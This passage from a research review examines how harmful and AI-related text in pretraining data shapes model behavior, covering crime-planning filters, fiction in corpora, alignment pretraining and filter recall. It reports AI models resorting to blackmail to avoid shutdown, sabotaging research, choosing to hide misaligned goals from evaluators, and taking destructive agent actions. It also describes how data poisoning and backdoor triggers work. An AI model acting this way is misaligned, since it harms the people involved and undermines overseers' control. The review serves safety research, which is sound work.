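If planning works the same way, a model learns it from a great many documents unrelated to crime. That assumption is very uncertain, because Ruis and colleagues studied only arithmetic, slopes and simple equations. The table gives a rough prediction for the different things a criminal plan requires.

| What the plan requires | Where else a model can learn it | Likely effect of removing criminal manuals |
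|---|---|---|
| Dividing a goal into steps | Project plans, recipes, computer code | Almost none |
| Knowing how an organization works | Textbooks, company websites | Small |
| Predicting how people will react | Novels, advice columns, sales guides | Small |
| Learning from earlier crimes | News, court records, fraud warnings | Small |
| Rare technical facts | A few specialized documents | Possibly large |

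A model trained without criminal manuals could probably still plan many crimes, including fraud, as the previous section suggested. It would have more trouble planning a crime that depends on an obscure technical process, unless someone gave it the missing details.

The weapons filters also removed far more than harmful planning content. O'Brien and colleagues' word list selects documents by subject, so it removes ordinary research papers along with documents written to help attackers. An equally thorough filter for fraud would have to remove accounting textbooks, news reports and advice for victims. The resulting model might be worse at fraud, but it would also be worse at bookkeeping and warning people about scams.

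Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a possible way to avoid such losses. During training, only a removable part of the network learns from text on a sensitive subject. Developers can then delete that part from the public version of the model and keep it in the version for trusted users. In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting it worked about as well as filtering. But Anthropic cautions that some dangerous abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them. Planning seems likely to be one of these abilities.

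No published experiment found so far has removed criminal manuals from a corpus and then tested a model's ability to plan crimes. Researchers could do this by training two otherwise identical models, one with the manuals and one without, and asking both to plan lawful and unlawful projects of similar difficulty. Experts would judge whether the plans would work, and the researchers would record refusals separately. If the filtered model did worse only on the unlawful projects, the other model must have learned something from the manuals that it did not learn from ordinary text. The researchers could then repeat the test with relevant reference material supplied to see whether the filtered model had only lacked facts.

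## Fiction and stories about misbehaving AI

Novels and stories also describe how people plan crimes. Creative writing makes up about 2% of cleaned web text, but we have found no published audit that counts the plans for harm in it, and no experiment that tests how crime fiction affects a model's behavior. Researchers have, however, tested the effect of text about AI systems, some of which is science fiction. In the main study, the rate at which a model picked the harmful option on a test fell from 45% to 9% when researchers added new text in which AIs behave well, equal to about 1% of the training data.

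### How much fiction there is

The best estimate for web text comes from Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*. They had language models label about a million web pages by topic and format, trained small classifiers to copy the labels, and ran them on 200 billion tokens of cleaned Common Crawl text. The 24 formats include creative writing, which covers short stories, chapters of novels, poems and song lyrics, and the 24 topics include crime and law.

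| Text | Creative writing | Crime and law |
|---|---|---|
| Cleaned Common Crawl | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| After the FineWeb-Edu filter | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| After the DCLM filter | 5.4% | 3.3% |
| Mix chosen to raise two test scores | 0.3% | 3.8% |

The FineWeb-Edu filter favors educational pages, while the DCLM filter favors text that resembles a reference set of mostly conversations with GPT-4. The last row is a mix that Wettig and colleagues predicted would do well on one test of knowledge and one of common sense. The share of creative writing is 18 times as high in one of these options as in another, although developers don't choose among them based on how much fiction they contain.

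The category probably misses some fiction. Each page gets only one format, so a story posted in a discussion forum may count as a comment section, and a film transcript counts as an audio transcript. Fan fiction has no category of its own. The classifier's labels also differed from the large model's on about 8% of the pages that the large model labeled with high confidence, which is a large error relative to the category's 2% share.

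Books are easier to identify as fiction. Researchers in Toronto and at MIT built BookCorpus from free self-published books on the website Smashwords. OpenAI used it to train its first GPT model, and Google used it to train BERT. Bandy and Vincent (2021), in *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, found that its 11,038 files contained only 7,185 different books, a few of which appeared five times. They also counted the genres in BookCorpus and in BookCorpusOpen, a newer version that is part of the Pile.

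| Genre | BookCorpus | BookCorpusOpen |
|---|---|---|
| Romance | 26.1% | 18.0% |
| Fantasy | 13.6% | 17.2% |
| Science fiction | 7.5% | 13.3% |
| Thriller | 5.9% | 7.4% |
| Mystery | 5.6% | 5.3% |
| Horror | 4.1% | 3.9% |
| Adventure | 3.5% | 11.5% |

Thrillers, mysteries and horror make up about a sixth of each collection. But authors apparently choose the genre labels, which don't reliably indicate what happens in a book. For example, one romance that Bandy and Vincent discuss opens with a warning about drug use and violence.

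They measured objectionable content only by searching for words from a common list of obscenities. About 1.3% of the sentences in BookCorpus contain one, and "oh, shit" accounts for 250 of those sentences. They did not measure violence or crime. They also found that, among the free books on Smashwords, a tenth of the authors wrote 59% of the words.

Two rough calculations put crime fiction at 0.06% and 0.3% of all tokens on the web. The lower estimate assumes that 3.1% of creative writing is about crime and law, the same share as for web text in general. The higher one assumes that a sixth of creative writing consists of thrillers, mysteries and horror, as in the book collections. Wettig and colleagues have published their labels, so someone could replace the lower estimate with a count.

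Both figures cover whole stories, most of which only depict crime, so the share that counts as harmful planning content is probably much smaller.

### Self-fulfilling misalignment

An AI system is misaligned if it acts against the intentions of the people who built it, for instance by deceiving them or resisting shutdown. People have written about such systems for decades, in science fiction and more recently in research that warns about them. Developers then deploy models trained on this text as AI assistants, often with a prompt that identifies them as such.

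The reasoning about contexts in the section on the minimum rate implies that an imitator should continue such a prompt the way texts about AI usually continue. If the AIs in those texts tend to scheme, the model may scheme too. OpenAI calls this self-fulfilling misalignment, in which agents trained on depictions of misaligned AI come to behave the same way. If this happens, the behavior would depend much more on this narrow kind of text than on the total share of harmful text in the corpus.

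### Four models with different text about AI

*Alignment Pretraining* reports the first controlled test of this idea. The researchers pretrained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens. The training data differed mainly in what it contained about AI:

- The unfiltered model had ordinary web text.
- The filtered model had the same text with most mentions of AI removed.
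- The "bad AI" model had unfiltered text plus about 1% of new documents in which AIs misbehave.
- The "good AI" model had unfiltered text plus about 1% of new documents in which AIs behave well.

Other language models wrote the new documents, which include research papers, news articles, lecture transcripts, science fiction passages and summaries of film plots. In each one, an AI faces a difficult situation and takes either the good or the bad action, and the text explains why the AI rejected the other.

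The test presents a model with a situation and two possible actions. In one question, an AI designing its successor can either give it the goals their developers specified or make it loyal to the AI's own goals and hide this from evaluators. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts about AI safety, and 1,503 based on a textbook. The new documents cover the situations in the article questions but not those in the textbook questions, so the second set tests whether the effect carries over to new situations.

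The table shows how often each model picked the misaligned action. The last two columns are for the same models after post-training, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

| Model | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Filtered | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
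| Bad AI added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Good AI added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

Adding documents about good AI had by far the largest effect, which also appeared on the textbook questions. Adding documents about bad AI raised the rate by six points on the article questions and made almost no difference on the textbook ones. The post-trained models that had trained on the good documents scored two to four percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

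The textbook questions are a fairly easy test of generalization. The same model wrote both sets of questions, and both sets deal with deception, power-seeking and resistance to oversight. A trained model could do well on the textbook questions by learning which option usually sounds right in this kind of question. The training data also included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to make the models familiar with the format.

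### What a score of 45% means

A model guessing at random would pick the misaligned action half the time. The unfiltered model picked it 45% of the time, which is close to chance, so the result is weak evidence that ordinary web text teaches a model to predict bad behavior from AI. The result also doesn't mean the model would misbehave in 45% of real situations, since the test supplies the misaligned option.

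The 51% for the bad AI model is also what guessing would produce. Models that got the new documents late in training provide better evidence that bad examples can teach bad behavior. The table shows results for the article questions.

| When the new documents were added | Bad AI, base | Good AI, base | Bad AI, post-trained | Good AI, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 50.8% | 9.2% | 20.9% | 9.3% |
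| During the last 50 billion tokens | 67.2% | 6.0% | 42.3% | 13.8% |
| In an extra billion tokens at the end | 73.5% | 0.9% | 42.6% | 9.4% |

The late versions used only about 500 million tokens of new documents, a tenth of the amount used for the first row. A rate of 73.5% is far above chance, and the same model reached 68% on the textbook questions, so it has evidently learned to choose the misaligned action.

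The filtered model's 31% is well below chance. This is harder to explain, because removing text about AI should leave a model with few expectations about how AI behaves, good or bad. The result may be because the aligned option often sounds like ordinary good conduct, such as reporting a problem or being open about a decision, which people do in many texts that have nothing to do with AI. The researchers didn't test this explanation.

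The filtered base model also looked worse on a second test, scoring higher than the unfiltered one on a personality questionnaire for Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The researchers think it had learned little about how an AI should answer, so its answers were closer to random.

### Is the model copying frequencies?

The results of adding documents about well-behaved AIs fit the idea that a model reproduces the frequencies in its corpus for a given context. Suppose that 2 of every 1,000 documents show an AI facing this kind of choice, and it behaves badly in one of them. A model that imitated this corpus perfectly and was told it is an AI would choose badly half the time. Adding 10 documents per 1,000 in which the AI behaves well would reduce this to 1 in 12, or 8%, although the share of bad documents in the whole corpus would hardly change. The measured drop, from 45% to 9%,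 is similar.

The results for documents about badly behaved AIs do not fit the same example. Adding 10 of these documents should raise the rate to 11 in 12, or 92%, but the measured rate was 51%, and even the late versions stayed well below 92%. The example's figures are invented and could be wrong, but whatever figures are used, it is hard to explain why one set of documents had such a large effect and a similar amount of the opposite material had so little.

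The order of the training data also has an effect that counting documents can't explain. The bad AI model's rate fell substantially near the start of the last 50 billion tokens, even though the share of bad documents stayed the same. The researchers have no clear explanation. They trained only one model of each kind because each cost roughly $35,000, so some of these oddities may be due to chance.

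Still, like Korbak and colleagues' markers, the documents about good AI lowered the rate in one context without removing anything harmful from the corpus.

### What the word list removed

The drop from 45% to 31% might seem to show what happens when developers remove stories about bad AI. But the filter removed much more than that. It worked in two ways:

1. It removed any document with a term from a list of about 220, such as "OpenAI", "LLM" or "HAL 9000", the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.
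2. It removed any document that contained both a term for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a word with negative associations, such as "dangerous" or "kills". The two could be anywhere in the document.

The filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, which the researchers replaced by repeating other documents. Many of the removed documents must have been harmless. One was a news report about a public meeting on the ethics of military AI. Another was a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free course on making professional contacts, followed by a remark about war between humans and an equally intelligent species. The list of filtered terms also included "transformer", the name of the network design behind most language models, so the filter probably removed some pages about electrical equipment too.

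The researchers chose recall over precision. They had labeled 230 documents about AIs or other nonhuman minds in conflict with people, and they wanted to catch all of them while removing less than 10% of the data. That makes sense for an experiment on whether text about AI matters at all, but the result can't show how much of the 14-point drop came from removing text about hostile robots, how much from removing safety research, and how much from removing everything else.

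The 9.3% also doesn't measure how common stories about misbehaving AI are. If the list caught nearly all of them, they make up less than 9.3% of the data, and probably much less.

### After post-training

Post-training narrowed but did not close the gaps between the models. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the good AI model picked the misaligned action 9% of the time on the article questions, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model.

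The model trained on documents about bad AI throughout scored 21%, better than the unfiltered model. The researchers compare this to Li and colleagues' finding that toxic text can make toxicity easier to suppress later. When the documents about bad AI came late, however, the post-trained models scored about 42%, worse than the unfiltered model. Stories about bad AI may therefore help or hurt the finished assistant, depending on when they appear in training.

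This post-training was fairly light. It used examples of good answers and pairs of better and worse answers, but no reinforcement learning, and its safety examples mostly concerned harmful requests from users rather than deception by the AI. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) report in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* that OpenAI followed up on the study and found that the effects tended to disappear when models were later trained to reason, with no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

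Baines and colleagues' own experiments suggest that the effects can be fragile. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens about AI clerks who assign crews to trading ships according to a fairness charter. They then fine-tuned it on assignments where the cheapest crew was also the one the charter favored. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when 2% of the fine-tuning examples favored the cheaper crew over the charter, that rate fell to 13%. In conversation, the model still recited and endorsed the charter about as often as before.

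They also tested rules the model had seen only in documents and never practiced in fine-tuning. A model trained on the charter followed these rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for one that had not seen it. The advantage shrank when the documents described the rules without examples of clerks applying them. This may be one reason stories could matter, since a story shows a character acting on its principles.

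### Good stories that had little effect

Most of the new documents in *Alignment Pretraining* were not stories, but the researchers also tested two collections of fiction. One contained public-domain novels, such as *Huckleberry Finn*, rewritten to include a loyal and cheerful AI companion. The other had 28,872 stories about a virtuous being identified only by a special token. Models trained on either collection chose the misaligned action much more often than models trained on the documents about high-stakes choices.

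The researchers offer two explanations. Most of a novel is about scenery, plot and other characters, so few of its tokens are about how the AI behaves. A small model may also be unable to infer from a scene of an AI being kind on a raft how it should act itself when someone wants to replace it.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to fiction because the more successful documents closely matched the test questions. Encouragingly, when the prompt told the model that it was the virtuous being from the second collection, it chose the misaligned action less often than the unfiltered model did. The model seems to have learned something about that character from the stories, but not about AI assistants in general.

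### Why an earlier Claude resorted to blackmail

Anthropic got better results from fiction when it used larger models. In 2025, it published tests in which AI models from several companies did harmful things in invented situations. In the best-known test, an AI that handles a company's emails learns that an employee, Kyle, is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Claude 4 and other models often threatened to reveal the affair.

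In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for such behavior. Anthropic's safety training might have rewarded it by accident. Another part of the later training, such as the part meant to improve the model's abilities, might have led to it. Or the safety training might not have covered situations like this one, so the model fell back on expectations from pretraining.

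Kutasov and colleagues now consider the third explanation largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations with a user, but in the blackmail test the model works by itself with software tools. They suggest that Claude treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it the way its pretraining data led it to expect.

Better safety examples reduced the bad behavior, and so did new pretraining-style documents, even when the later training stayed the same. Further reinforcement learning also made the models better behaved, which would be surprising if reinforcement learning had caused the problem.

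All of this evidence is indirect. A remedy can work without removing the original cause, so its success doesn't establish what the cause was. The third finding is more informative because it counts against the alternative explanations, but the reinforcement learning in that experiment used only environments designed to make the model harmless. Reinforcement learning on coding or other tasks could still have contributed to the blackmail.

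### What's in a name

One result supports the idea that the model draws on expectations about characters. In a related test, where an AI has the chance to sabotage cancer research, Kutasov and colleagues changed only the AI's name in the prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name than when it was called Claude.

It seems that safety training partly attached good behavior to a character called Claude, and that an AI with a different name benefited less. If the training had changed how the model behaves in general, the name shouldn't matter much. The rate was still fairly high under the name Claude, so the name is only part of the explanation. The test also can't show where the model learned what to expect of other AIs.

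### Training on better stories

Kutasov and colleagues then tried to change those expectations by generating fictional stories about AIs that act according to Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. None of the stories was specifically about blackmail or designed to resemble the tests.

They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories and then on ordinary chat examples. It misbehaved significantly less in the tests than a model given only the chat examples.

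A larger experiment combined stories with documents that discuss the constitution directly, and the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. That drop can't be attributed to the stories alone. A separate comparison better measures their effect. Adding about 12,000 stories (30 million tokens) to the other documents reduced blackmail and other misbehavior by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

These stories differ from the rewritten novels that failed in the smaller models. Many show an AI in a difficult conversation, with a narrator describing the AI's thoughts and the reasons for its decisions. Kutasov and colleagues wanted the character to show good mental health, for example by setting boundaries and staying calm under criticism. They say they don't know whether this matters, or whether any stories about kind and ethical AIs would work as well.

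The two studies also used different models and tests, so the contrast doesn't show which feature of the stories made the difference. The comparison models had no extra stories, so some of the benefit might also come from stories without AI.

Separate work by Anthropic supports the general method. Its researchers trained models on 41 million tokens of documents about how a model should behave, then fine-tuned them on between 1,250 and 80,000 examples of good behavior. These models did better than models fine-tuned on the examples alone at every number of examples tested.

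### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

Leistner's Euronews article, *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reports a stronger claim. It says the company thinks fictional stories online led Claude to attempt blackmail, and quotes a post on X in which Anthropic blames "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

Besides fiction, research papers about deceptive AI, news reports about those papers and forum arguments all describe AIs that want to survive at people's expense. Kutasov and colleagues write only that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. Their experiments added good stories but did not test whether removing bad ones from the pretraining data would stop the blackmail.

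*Alignment Pretraining* came closest to testing removal, but its word list took out fiction and nonfiction together. It also used much smaller models, which the researchers did not consider capable of multi-step tasks like the one in the blackmail test. To find out whether science fiction was responsible, a developer would have to pretrain a capable model without science fiction but with the rest of the text about AI, then give the model the same later training as Claude 4.

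The success of training on good stories is weak evidence about what caused the misbehavior, because training on other material can also reduce it. Kutasov and colleagues also fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user describes an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. The conversations contained no AI under threat and told no stories about one. The average rate of misbehavior on three tests, including the blackmail test, still fell from 22% to about 1%, but this doesn't show that a lack of such conversations caused the original behavior.

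The plot of a story may also matter more than whether its main character is an AI. A secret affair, a threatened employee and a folder of incriminating emails would suggest blackmail to a reader of thrillers, whether the employee is a person or a machine. If Claude treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story, it could have learned how such stories continue from ordinary crime fiction, even if its training data had contained no stories about evil robots.

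## What filters miss and whether the share of bad data matters

Even a good filter leaves harmful text in a large corpus. One of the better filters would leave about 0.8% of Common Crawl toxic and miss more than half of the pages that promote hate or violence. The effect of the remaining text is less clear, because a model's behavior does not simply follow the share of bad text in its training data. In experiments, a few hundred planted documents had the same effect in small and large corpora, and models learned bad behavior from data that looked harmless.

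### How much gets through

Mendu and colleagues trained a small classifier, HarmFormer, to copy GPT-4o's labels for toxic pages. It found 81% of the toxic pages in a test set. If a share t of a corpus is toxic and a filter has recall r, the share that gets through is

t × (1 − r)

GPT-4o labeled 4.1% of Common Crawl toxic, so HarmFormer would leave in about 0.8% (4.1% × 0.19). The table shows the same calculation for each kind of harm, with all shares as percentages of the original pages.

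| Category | Toxic before filtering | HarmFormer's recall | Toxic after filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate and violence | 0.2% | 44% | 0.11% |
| Ideological harm | 0.2% | 57% | 0.09% |
| Sexual content | 2.2% | 88% | 0.26% |
| Illegal activities | 0.8% | 75% | 0.20% |
| Self-inflicted harm | 0.9% | 88% | 0.11% |
| Any category | 4.1% | 81% | 0.78% |

HarmFormer does well overall largely because it is good at finding sexual content. Filtering with it reduces the categories closest to harmful planning (hate and violence, and illegal activities) from about 1.0% of pages to 0.3%. At that rate, a corpus of three billion web documents, about the size of Olmo 3's, would still contain up to nine million such documents.

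HarmFormer may miss more toxic pages than the test showed, because the test measured agreement with GPT-4o, which missed 21% of the pages that human experts considered toxic and 39% of those about hate and violence. If HarmFormer caught none of the pages that GPT-4o missed, its recall by the experts' standard would be about 64% overall and 27% for hate and violence. It probably catches some of them, so its true recall is probably higher.

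### The price of higher recall

Developers can make a filter stricter by lowering the score at which it removes a page. It then catches more harmful pages but also discards more harmless ones, which are far more common. Suppose a million pages include 2,000 that promote hate or violence. The false positive rates in this table are invented, but any real filter has a similar trade-off.

| Recall | False positive rate | Harmful pages left | Harmless pages lost | Harmless pages lost per harmful page removed |
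|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44% | 0.05% | 1,120 | 499 | 0.6 |
| 80% | 1% | 400 | 9,980 | 6 |
| 95% | 5% | 100 | 49,900 | 26 |
| 99% | 20% | 20 | 199,600 | 101 |

HarmFormer's precision for hate and violence was 59% in its test, close to the figure in the first row. But Mendu and colleagues deliberately left most safe pages out of the test set, so HarmFormer's precision on Common Crawl would be lower. The strong biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* had a similar problem, since most of the documents it removed were probably not on the target subject.

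Filters also remove some kinds of harmless pages more than others. Most of HarmFormer's false positives are pages that only report an incident, which GPT-4o also has trouble classifying, so a stricter setting would probably remove a lot of journalism about violence.

### A fixed number of planted documents

Data poisoning means planting text in training data to give a model a hidden behavior. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an attack's success depends on the share or the number of planted documents. The researchers pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models more ordinary text. The planted documents taught a model to write gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase.

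At every model size, 250 documents were enough, but 100 were not. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest one, so cutting the share by a factor of more than 20 gave no protection. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. The number of planted examples still determined success when they increased the number of harmless examples from 1,000 to 100,000.

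If ordinary harmful pages worked like this, filtering would be nearly hopeless, because a filter would need a recall above 99.999% to reduce 30 million pages about violence and crime to 250.

But a planted phrase has a property that most harmful text lacks. It appears nowhere else in the corpus, so gibberish follows it every time, no matter how much other text the developers add. Compare it with 250 fraudulent letters that open just like real letters from a bank:

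| Opening | Bad continuations in a small corpus | Bad continuations in a corpus 20 times as large |
|---|---|---|
| Planted phrase | 250 of 250 (100%) | 250 of 250 (100%) |
| Letter from a "bank" | 250 of 100,000 (0.25%) | 250 of 2,000,000 (0.0125%) |

A model that reproduces how often each continuation follows a given context should therefore respond to the phrase with gibberish at any corpus size, once it has seen enough examples to learn the pattern. It should also produce fraud less often as the number of honest letters grows. The poisoning result is compatible with imitation, but it contradicts the idea that reducing the share of bad text always makes a model safer.

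Some harmful text resembles a planted phrase, such as the jargon of a closed criminal forum or the slogans of a small violent movement. Adding ordinary text to the training data would do little to weaken what a model learns from this harmful text, much as a smaller harmful share barely lengthens the prompt an attacker needs.

Without the trigger phrase, the poisoned models behaved normally. In a related experiment, phrases that looked similar rarely set off the planted behavior. This suggests that a model can confine the effect of bad data to the context in which the data appeared, although gibberish at a rate of 0.00016% would be too rare to notice. Souly and colleagues also found that further training on clean text weakened the behavior, but did not test whether it would survive realistic post-training.

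When planted text looks like ordinary discussion, the share matters more. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) measured how often a model preferred one of two named entities after training on comments that favored it. In a 65-million-parameter base model, the preference rose by 3.0 percentage points when the comments made up 0.001% of tokens, 9.5 points at 0.01%, and 18.6 points at 0.1%. By these figures, a filter that removed 90% of the comments would cut the effect by only about half to two thirds.

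Other results are also evidence against a universal number of documents. For a more complex planted behavior, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) reports a success rate of at most 1.4% after later training when the planted share was 0.01% or less. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding clean examples to a fixed set of bad fine-tuning examples can strengthen the unwanted behavior. The effect depended heavily on the kind of clean data, and the behavior almost never appeared when that data was general instructions.

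### Bad habits from clean-looking data

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) found that a student can acquire its teacher's traits from text unrelated to those traits, an effect called subliminal learning.

In one experiment, a misaligned teacher model wrote sequences of numbers. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, and trained a student model on the rest. The student gave misaligned answers to neutral questions about 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of well-behaved teachers.

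In another experiment, the teacher wrote solutions to grade-school math problems. A filter removed 56% of the solutions because they were wrong or suggested misalignment. The student still gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, including some that recommended murder.

The effect appeared only when the teacher and student had the same base model or closely matched ones. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. In a simple case, both models start with the same parameters, and training then changes the teacher's by a small amount Δ. On any text, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J describes how outputs respond to parameters. If the student takes a small step to reduce the squared difference, its parameters change in proportion to JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

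Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves in the opposite direction from the teacher's change, and usually moves partly in the same direction, whatever the text is about. The theorem covers only one small step, so it doesn't predict how much of a trait the student will pick up over a whole training run.

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) reports a similar effect in AI agents. The teacher model tended to delete files and accounts. The student model learned only from the teacher's plans for harmless tasks, after a filter had removed every plan that mentioned deletion. On ambiguous new tasks, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a simulation where actions had consequences, 33.9% of the student's runs ended with something permanently destroyed, compared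 with 6.4% of the original model's.

A language model checked each of the 1,200 remaining plans and removed only one, and the students trained afterwards were no safer. However, results on the first measure ranged from 8.8% to 59.8% between training runs. Some of the effect also came from the training format, since a student whose teacher had learned reversible actions instead still chose a destructive one 6.9% of the time. In the simulation, 11.2% of that student's runs ended in destruction, so the format explains only a small part of the result there.

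The keyword filter discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans, and the selection of tasks that survived may itself have revealed something about the teacher. Dang and colleagues could not identify what transmitted the habit.

Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a low-compute form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on to the network. In the paper's tests, the effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. It also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student model named the wolf as its favorite animal in 50.4% of answers when the instructions matched those used in its training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers left them out.

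In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did find the effect when they trained all the parameters of a small base model. They also found a much weaker effect between models with different starting parameters, corpora and designs. Among the students that beat every control, the median increase in the teacher's preference was 35 percentage points when the teacher and student were the same model, and 0.8 points when their starting parameters and the order of their training data differed. Like Nief and colleagues, they tested harmless preferences, so their results may not apply to dangerous behavior.

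Tang and colleagues also show that the data can contain traces of the trait that no reader would notice. In one family of models, artificial sequences that matched only the teacher's number frequencies preserved 40% to 92% of the effect. A filter that checks one example at a time can't detect a pattern like this. Other defenses may work better. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) reports a method that identifies and prevents the transfer, and *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reducing it by changing how the student trains.

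These results suggest a limited risk for pretraining on the web. A new base model usually starts from random parameters, so text from unrelated chatbots should pass on few hidden traits. The risk seems greater when a developer trains a model on the output of its earlier versions. A corpus with no visibly harmful text can then still produce a harmful model, so an estimate of dangerous behavior proportional to the share of harmful text would be too low. But training on model output doesn't set an unavoidable minimum rate of dangerous behavior, because models trained on the output of well-behaved models rarely misbehaved.

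### Large models tolerate junk

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tests whether developers need to filter for quality at all. It compares models of 15 million to 7 billion parameters trained on unfiltered samples of Common Crawl with models trained on five filtered versions. Small models did better with most of the filters, but from 330 million parameters upward, the unfiltered text gave the best results after enough training.

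Adding random strings of letters to the training data did little damage to the larger models, and adding documents with shuffled words often helped. But Mohri and colleagues predict that training on all of Common Crawl would beat training on a popular filtered version only when the training run reaches about 10^30 calculations, some 2,000 times their estimate for the largest runs so far.

The study mainly measured how well the models predicted three collections of relatively clean text, and it also tested common sense and basic science. It did not measure toxic output or compliance with harmful requests, and the models had no post-training. Mohri and colleagues argue that Common Crawl contains little "actively harmful" content, by which they mean factual errors. A model that gets better at predicting ordinary text by training on unfiltered data may also have learned a lot from guides to fraud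 in that data.

Even by these measures, bad data can harm large models. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) finds that the damage to a model's predictions on clean text grows as a power of the corrupted share. The exponent depends on the model's size and how long it trains, so halving the share doesn't generally halve the damage.

One of Mohri and colleagues' results bears on the minimum rate of harm. Models trained with extra shuffled documents predicted ordinary text better on average, but not on the first token. At that point, nothing in the context shows whether the document is shuffled, so the model's prediction has to reflect the mix of documents in its corpus. After a few words, the context makes this clear, and the shuffled training documents no longer hurt the model's predictions. Harmful text may work the same way, which would fit the earlier argument that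 its share of the corpus matters much less once the context is clearly harmless.

Mohri and colleagues also offer a simple theory of when filtering helps. They assume that a model's prediction in a given context reflects the training examples most similar to it. Let P be the share of those examples that are good, a the fraction of good ones that a filter keeps, and b the fraction of bad ones that it keeps. Filtering then lowers the loss on good text by

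−ln(P + (1 − P) × b/a)

This is positive only if b is smaller than a, so the filter must remove a larger fraction of the bad examples than of the good ones.

The same reasoning applies to harmful text. Suppose a corpus contains 90 pages that warn about a scam and 10 that teach it. A filter that keeps all the warnings and half the instructions reduces the harmful share of these pages from 10% to about 5%. A filter that misclassifies many of the warnings as instructions might keep 30 warnings and 5 instructions, which would raise the harmful share to about 14%. Both filters make the corpus as a whole less toxic, but the second could make a model more likely to teach the scam when someone brings it up. On average, HarmFormer removes a much larger share of toxic pages than of harmless ones, but it tends to flag news reports, which could have this effect for some subjects.

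## How later training changes the inherited rate

The fourth premise of the argument for a minimum rate is that post-training does not remove what a model learned from harmful text. Experiments support a weaker claim, that harmful behavior can return after a little further training. How often a finished system misbehaves depends heavily on how its developer trained it. In one test, the rate of cheating ranged from 0.8% to 62.8% across current models. Post-training can also create dangerous behavior, so a minimum set by the pretraining data would be only part of the total rate.

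### Drift back toward pretraining behavior

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, argue that post-trained models are elastic, meaning that they tend to return to their pretraining behavior when someone trains them further. Their theory treats a model as a way of compressing text, since text that a model predicts well takes fewer bits to store. It involves three sets of data: a large pretraining set, a small alignment set, and an even smaller set that disturbs the model. As the disturbing set grows, the model's fit to the alignment data worsens faster than its fit to the pretraining data, by a factor of roughly

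k = size of the pretraining set / size of the alignment set

Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the softer spring further. With Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion pretraining tokens and a hypothetical billion tokens of alignment data, k, the ratio of the two, would be about 6,000.

That number is not a forecast, because the proof assumes that the model learns from all three sets together. In practice, developers do the alignment training last, and the order of training can matter a great deal, as it did for documents about AI. Ji and colleagues also had to assume a particular statistical distribution for the data, and they call this assumption the theory's main limitation.

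In the first experiment, researchers fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved each model at three points during training. They then trained earlier versions on the output of later ones, and later versions on the output of earlier ones. Loss was lower for the later versions trained on earlier output in all 27 comparisons, although some gaps were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). The lower loss could also mean that the earlier versions wrote more predictable text, so this is fairly weak evidence that models resist alignment.

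The second experiment is more relevant to safety. Ji and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers, then on 100 to 2,000 unsafe ones. The models trained on more safe answers started out safer but got worse faster and ended up less safe. The decline then leveled off, which they interpret as the model approaching its pretraining behavior. The initial drop was steeper for larger models, up to 7 billion parameters, and for models pretrained on more text.

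The second round of training used unsafe answers, so the models may simply have learned to imitate them. Maini and colleagues' experiment avoids this problem because they trained their models on harmless math problems, which still weakened the models' refusals.

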